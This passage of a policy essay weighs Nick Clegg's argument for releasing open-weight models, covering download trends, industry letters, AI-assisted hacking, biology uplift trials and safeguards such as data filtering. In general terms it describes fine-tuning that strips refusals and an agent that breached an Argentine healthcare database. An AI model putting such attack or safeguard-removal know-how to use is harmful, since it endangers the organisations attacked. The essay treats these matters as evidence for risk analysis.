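Lambert and Brand found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, nearly twice as many as Llama. Qwen's share of newly published adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. Researchers also moved towards Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Qwen made up nearly half of the open-weight choices in academic papers that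 used a single family of models, but warns against reading this as a broad movement towards open science.

Clegg, who had left Meta by then, accepted the change cheerfully. "The leading open source models are now all Chinese," he told City AM in spring 2026, and he would not be "particularly squeamish" about using them. He said they might give a poor answer about Tiananmen Square, but a British organisation could run them free on its own computers and customise them. He sits on the board of Nscale, which builds data centres that could host such models. His answer is consistent with his 2023 argument, because someone who holds the weights need not send data to the company that made them. He also drops any idea that openness would keep the leading models in American hands.

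In July 2026, while the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, about 25 American companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models let start-ups and universities build without training their own model, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They were largely repeating Clegg's case, with a patriotic purpose added. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported that China's president, Xi Jinping, had also praised openness in AI a week earlier.

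By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included OpenAI, which in 2023 had called its early openness a mistake. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open weights, but warned of their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks.

The list of signatories gives some support to Widder, West and Whittaker. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips, so all four can profit when more people run their own models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that some signatories also used Chinese open models themselves. Meta signed too, endorsing distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal way to improve AI. Its Llama 2 licence had forbidden developers to use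 the model this way to benefit a rival.

### Whether power dispersed or moved

Open release has spread control over how people use models, since thousands of organisations can now run and alter one without asking its maker. Control over making the leading models has spread less widely. *Artificial Intelligence* measures market concentration with an index on which 10,000 means one supplier has the whole market. By usage, the model market scores about 500 (very fragmented) when the study counts firms separately, but over 5,000 when it groups them by country. Chinese and American organisations released 147 of the 164 frontier models in its sample for 2025.

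Alibaba took over some of Meta's former position among open models. In February 2026 people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than twice as often as the models of the next eight major developers combined. Lambert and Brand attribute much of this to Qwen's small models. But Alibaba did not dominate every kind of use. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led the open models in January on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

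It is hard to say how much Llama 2 contributed to this. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba spent heavily on training their own models, and they might have released them whatever Meta did. But Meta's share of new adaptations dropped from 44% to 11% in eighteen months, which would have been unlikely if building on Llama had locked developers in. They could leave whenever somebody offered a better free model, though nearly everyone able to offer one was in China or the United States.

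## Was there time for safeguards to develop?

Clegg's case depended on a judgement about timing, because a sensible policy of releasing models can become reckless as the models get stronger. In the passage that Social Media Today quotes, he placed AI in the "foothills" and wrote that "there’s time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop".

This amounts to three claims: Llama 2 was not dangerous, dangerous models were some way off, and safeguards would be ready by the time those models arrived. The evidence that Llama 2 was not dangerous is fairly good, but the claim about safeguards has turned out to be too hopeful.

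### From Llama 2 to the agents of 2026

Clegg was probably right about Llama 2 itself. By early 2024, researchers had found little evidence that models like it added much to what a criminal could already do with other tools. Llama 2 was also too bad at programming to be much use in a serious cyberattack.

His claim that dangerous models were some way off is harder to test, because he described the danger in terms close to science fiction. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that the warnings concerned AI that "develops some autonomy and agency", thinks for itself and can reproduce itself. Llama 2 replied to a message and stopped, but by 2026 developers were running models as agents, which work towards a goal through many steps and operate other software. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies, including Meta, gained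 access to real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These models showed some of the autonomy Clegg described, though they were far from superintelligent.

On 1 December 2026, less than three and a half years after Clegg's article, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has built. The institute had planted no flaw for them to find, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. Clegg had mentioned 24 months or 24 years to NPR, and for hacking, 24 months was a much better guess.

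### What attackers and novices have done

A model's test score doesn't show what people will do with the model. In September 2026, Martin noted that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such hacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. They combined these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

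Johnson also reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described at a conference. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a common flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database. Loui said many attackers did well enough with older models, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome".

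The framework supplies much of the ability in such attacks because it gives the model tools and a memory and determines when a person needs to step in. An open model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, without any change to its weights, if somebody builds a better framework for it. Clegg did not account for this in his argument about timing, which treated danger as a matter of how advanced the model is. A developer who finds a model harmless at release cannot know what people will later attach to it.

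Still, the NCSC's findings give only limited support to Clegg's critics. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also says the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, though future frameworks may be stealthier. The agency mentions open models and illegal resellers together, so its findings also can't show how many attacks would have failed if nobody had published any weights. But the developer of a closed model can at least cut off a reseller it discovers.

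In biology, the best evidence is more favourable to Clegg. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin.

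This trial is more informative than RAND's earlier one because participants had to do the work, not just plan it. It suggests that even two years after Clegg's article, leading models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't cover people with some training, or the models of late 2026. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

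### The cost of running a strong model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave access to only a few partners. Some people argued that an equally capable open model would arrive before anyone could repair the software it might attack. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, replied in the Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that far fewer people can run such a model than can download it. He guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest Llama 2. At that size, running it would take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He wrote that publishing the weights would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

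A cost that high would stop a teenager, but not a government or a successful criminal gang. It also protects people only from the largest models, and the attackers the NCSC described were getting results with cheap ones.

Lambert makes a stronger argument from the delay between closed and open models, which he put at 6 to 18 months and called "a total blessing". During that time people can see what the new models do and prepare for open versions. This improves on Clegg's claim about timing because it holds even if dangerous models are close, as long as defenders get them first. The measurements from 2026 suggest a shorter delay, roughly four to ten months depending on the test. Lambert himself was unsure how much software people could repair in the time available. He accepted that cyber abuse might prove a "red line", making it "morally grey" to release models above a certain ability.

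### Safeguards that survive a download

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models.

A developer can at least take this into account before a release. In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for extra tests. Özcan and colleagues describe how the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it would be if somebody else did the same. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Fine-tuning of this kind is a much better test for an open model than checking how often the original version refuses. But OpenAI set its own standard, and a comparison with existing models becomes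 easier to pass with every release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

A more durable safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove text about biological threats, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

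The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. An attacker now had to find the missing material and train the model on it, rather than just recover information already in the model.

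However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering also works only if the dangerous knowledge is fairly separate from useful knowledge. That may be true of some parts of biology, but it is much less true of hacking, because a model that is very good at writing and understanding programs is also good at finding their flaws. Lambert suspected that a model could learn most hacking skills just by becoming extremely good at programming.

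Moonshot has since tried filtering on its leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up performance voluntarily, but the model it released is still far better at hacking than the previous one.

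Clegg's word "guardrails" can also cover protections outside the model. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stronger security for power grids, and shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models. They found that progress on such standards was scattered and that each developer still decided for itself what to release.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of people having time and not using it. NCSC officials described known weaknesses that organisations should have fixed sooner, some caused by decades of neglect. Clegg was right that there was time to develop guardrails, in the sense that nothing about the technology prevented it. But he gave no reason to expect companies and governments to do the work before they needed it, and many didn't.

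### Meta's own timetable

Meta had to judge the timing itself whenever it finished a new model. In January 2024, the week Zuckerberg set out his aim of open general intelligence, Clegg maintained in a post that the AI tools of the day "don't come close" to the superintelligence of science fiction.

That July Meta released a new generation of Llama. TIME reported that Meta called the largest version the first open model to reach the frontier. A year earlier Clegg had reassured people that Llama 2 was not a frontier model, which Meta could no longer say of its newest release. In a manifesto published with the models, Zuckerberg instead argued that if everyone had AI of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep less sophisticated wrongdoers in check.

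Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI objected that defenders have to be lucky every time and attackers only once. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that countries with fewer resources would be in much greater danger. So far the evidence supports the critics, at least on hacking. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. The agency did not consider autonomous defensive systems mature enough to rely on.

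In February 2025, shortly after Clegg left, Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*. Unlike his article, it set out levels of risk for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable one, Meta would stop developing it. Meta continued to release models openly after adopting the framework, publishing the weights of Llama 4 two months later.

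In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks criticised Meta and OpenAI for moves of this kind and warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or control. Meta's flagship open releases then stopped. It never released Behemoth, the largest model planned for the Llama 4 family, and when a rebuilt team produced a new model, Muse Spark, Meta initially withheld the weights.

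Commercial motives explain this pause better than safety concerns do. According to Siegler, in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, Meta had fallen behind, spent billions on new staff and data centres, and turned to closed models because closed models seemed to have won. Zuckerberg's stated concern was about superintelligence, which Meta had not built. Siegler judged even the later Muse Spark 1.2 to be very good but not at the frontier, so withholding such a model could have kept little from anyone with access to rivals' better ones.

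In August 2026 Meta returned to open releases with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing, and warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign competitors get ahead. Siegler's explanation is more commercial. He argues that Chinese companies had shown that customers would accept open models that were nearly as good as the best closed ones and much cheaper, and that no leading American company was offering its best model openly.

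Both explanations may be true, since Meta had been arguing against concentrated control since 2023. But Meta did not justify its return by citing a new way to make open weights safe. The main new safeguard Axios reports is a procedure that lets Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. Siegler expected Meta to open models only after they had been available for a while, and to keep its best one closed. This policy would give defenders some of the delay Lambert valued, though the timing would depend as much on Meta's commercial position as on how dangerous the models were.

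### Clegg's view since leaving Meta

By September 2025, when he published his book *How to Save the Internet*, Clegg was somewhat more critical of the industry's speed. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, that technology companies were moving too fast to stop and think about the "minefield" of AI. He also said the race had brought out Zuckerberg's "most ferociously competitive" side and that Meta needed to explain better what it was all for. His main concern, however, was that the United States would try to dominate AI instead of cooperating with its allies.

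Clegg has remained enthusiastic about using AI. Dunn (2026), in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, reports that he was "delighted" at the prospect of AI teaching millions of children. By then he had joined Nscale and Efekta, a company that sells AI teaching software, so he had a financial interest in AI's success. This doesn't make him wrong, but, as at Meta, he was not a disinterested judge of the risks.

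Clegg has hardly changed his view of the most extreme dangers. In October 2026 he called technology leaders' warnings "apocalyptic hyperbole" and dismissed as "just nonsense" the idea that AI would become a Terminator-like robot and "zap us all" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). In 2023 he had used almost the same words about Wendy Hall's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

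Clegg now puts more emphasis on guardrails. At a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, he said AI companies could not go on marking their "own homework" for another 10 or 20 years. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that he wanted minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everyone. He thus accepted that voluntary measures would not be enough, though he was responding mainly to public anger about AI rather than a particular danger.

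Clegg added that these standards need not include testing before release. This is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can correct or withdraw it if later tests go badly, but only testing before release can keep a dangerous version of an open-weight model out of circulation. He also said in Amsterdam that generative AI empowers each individual. That would include attackers, such as the person who attacked the healthcare organisation in Argentina.
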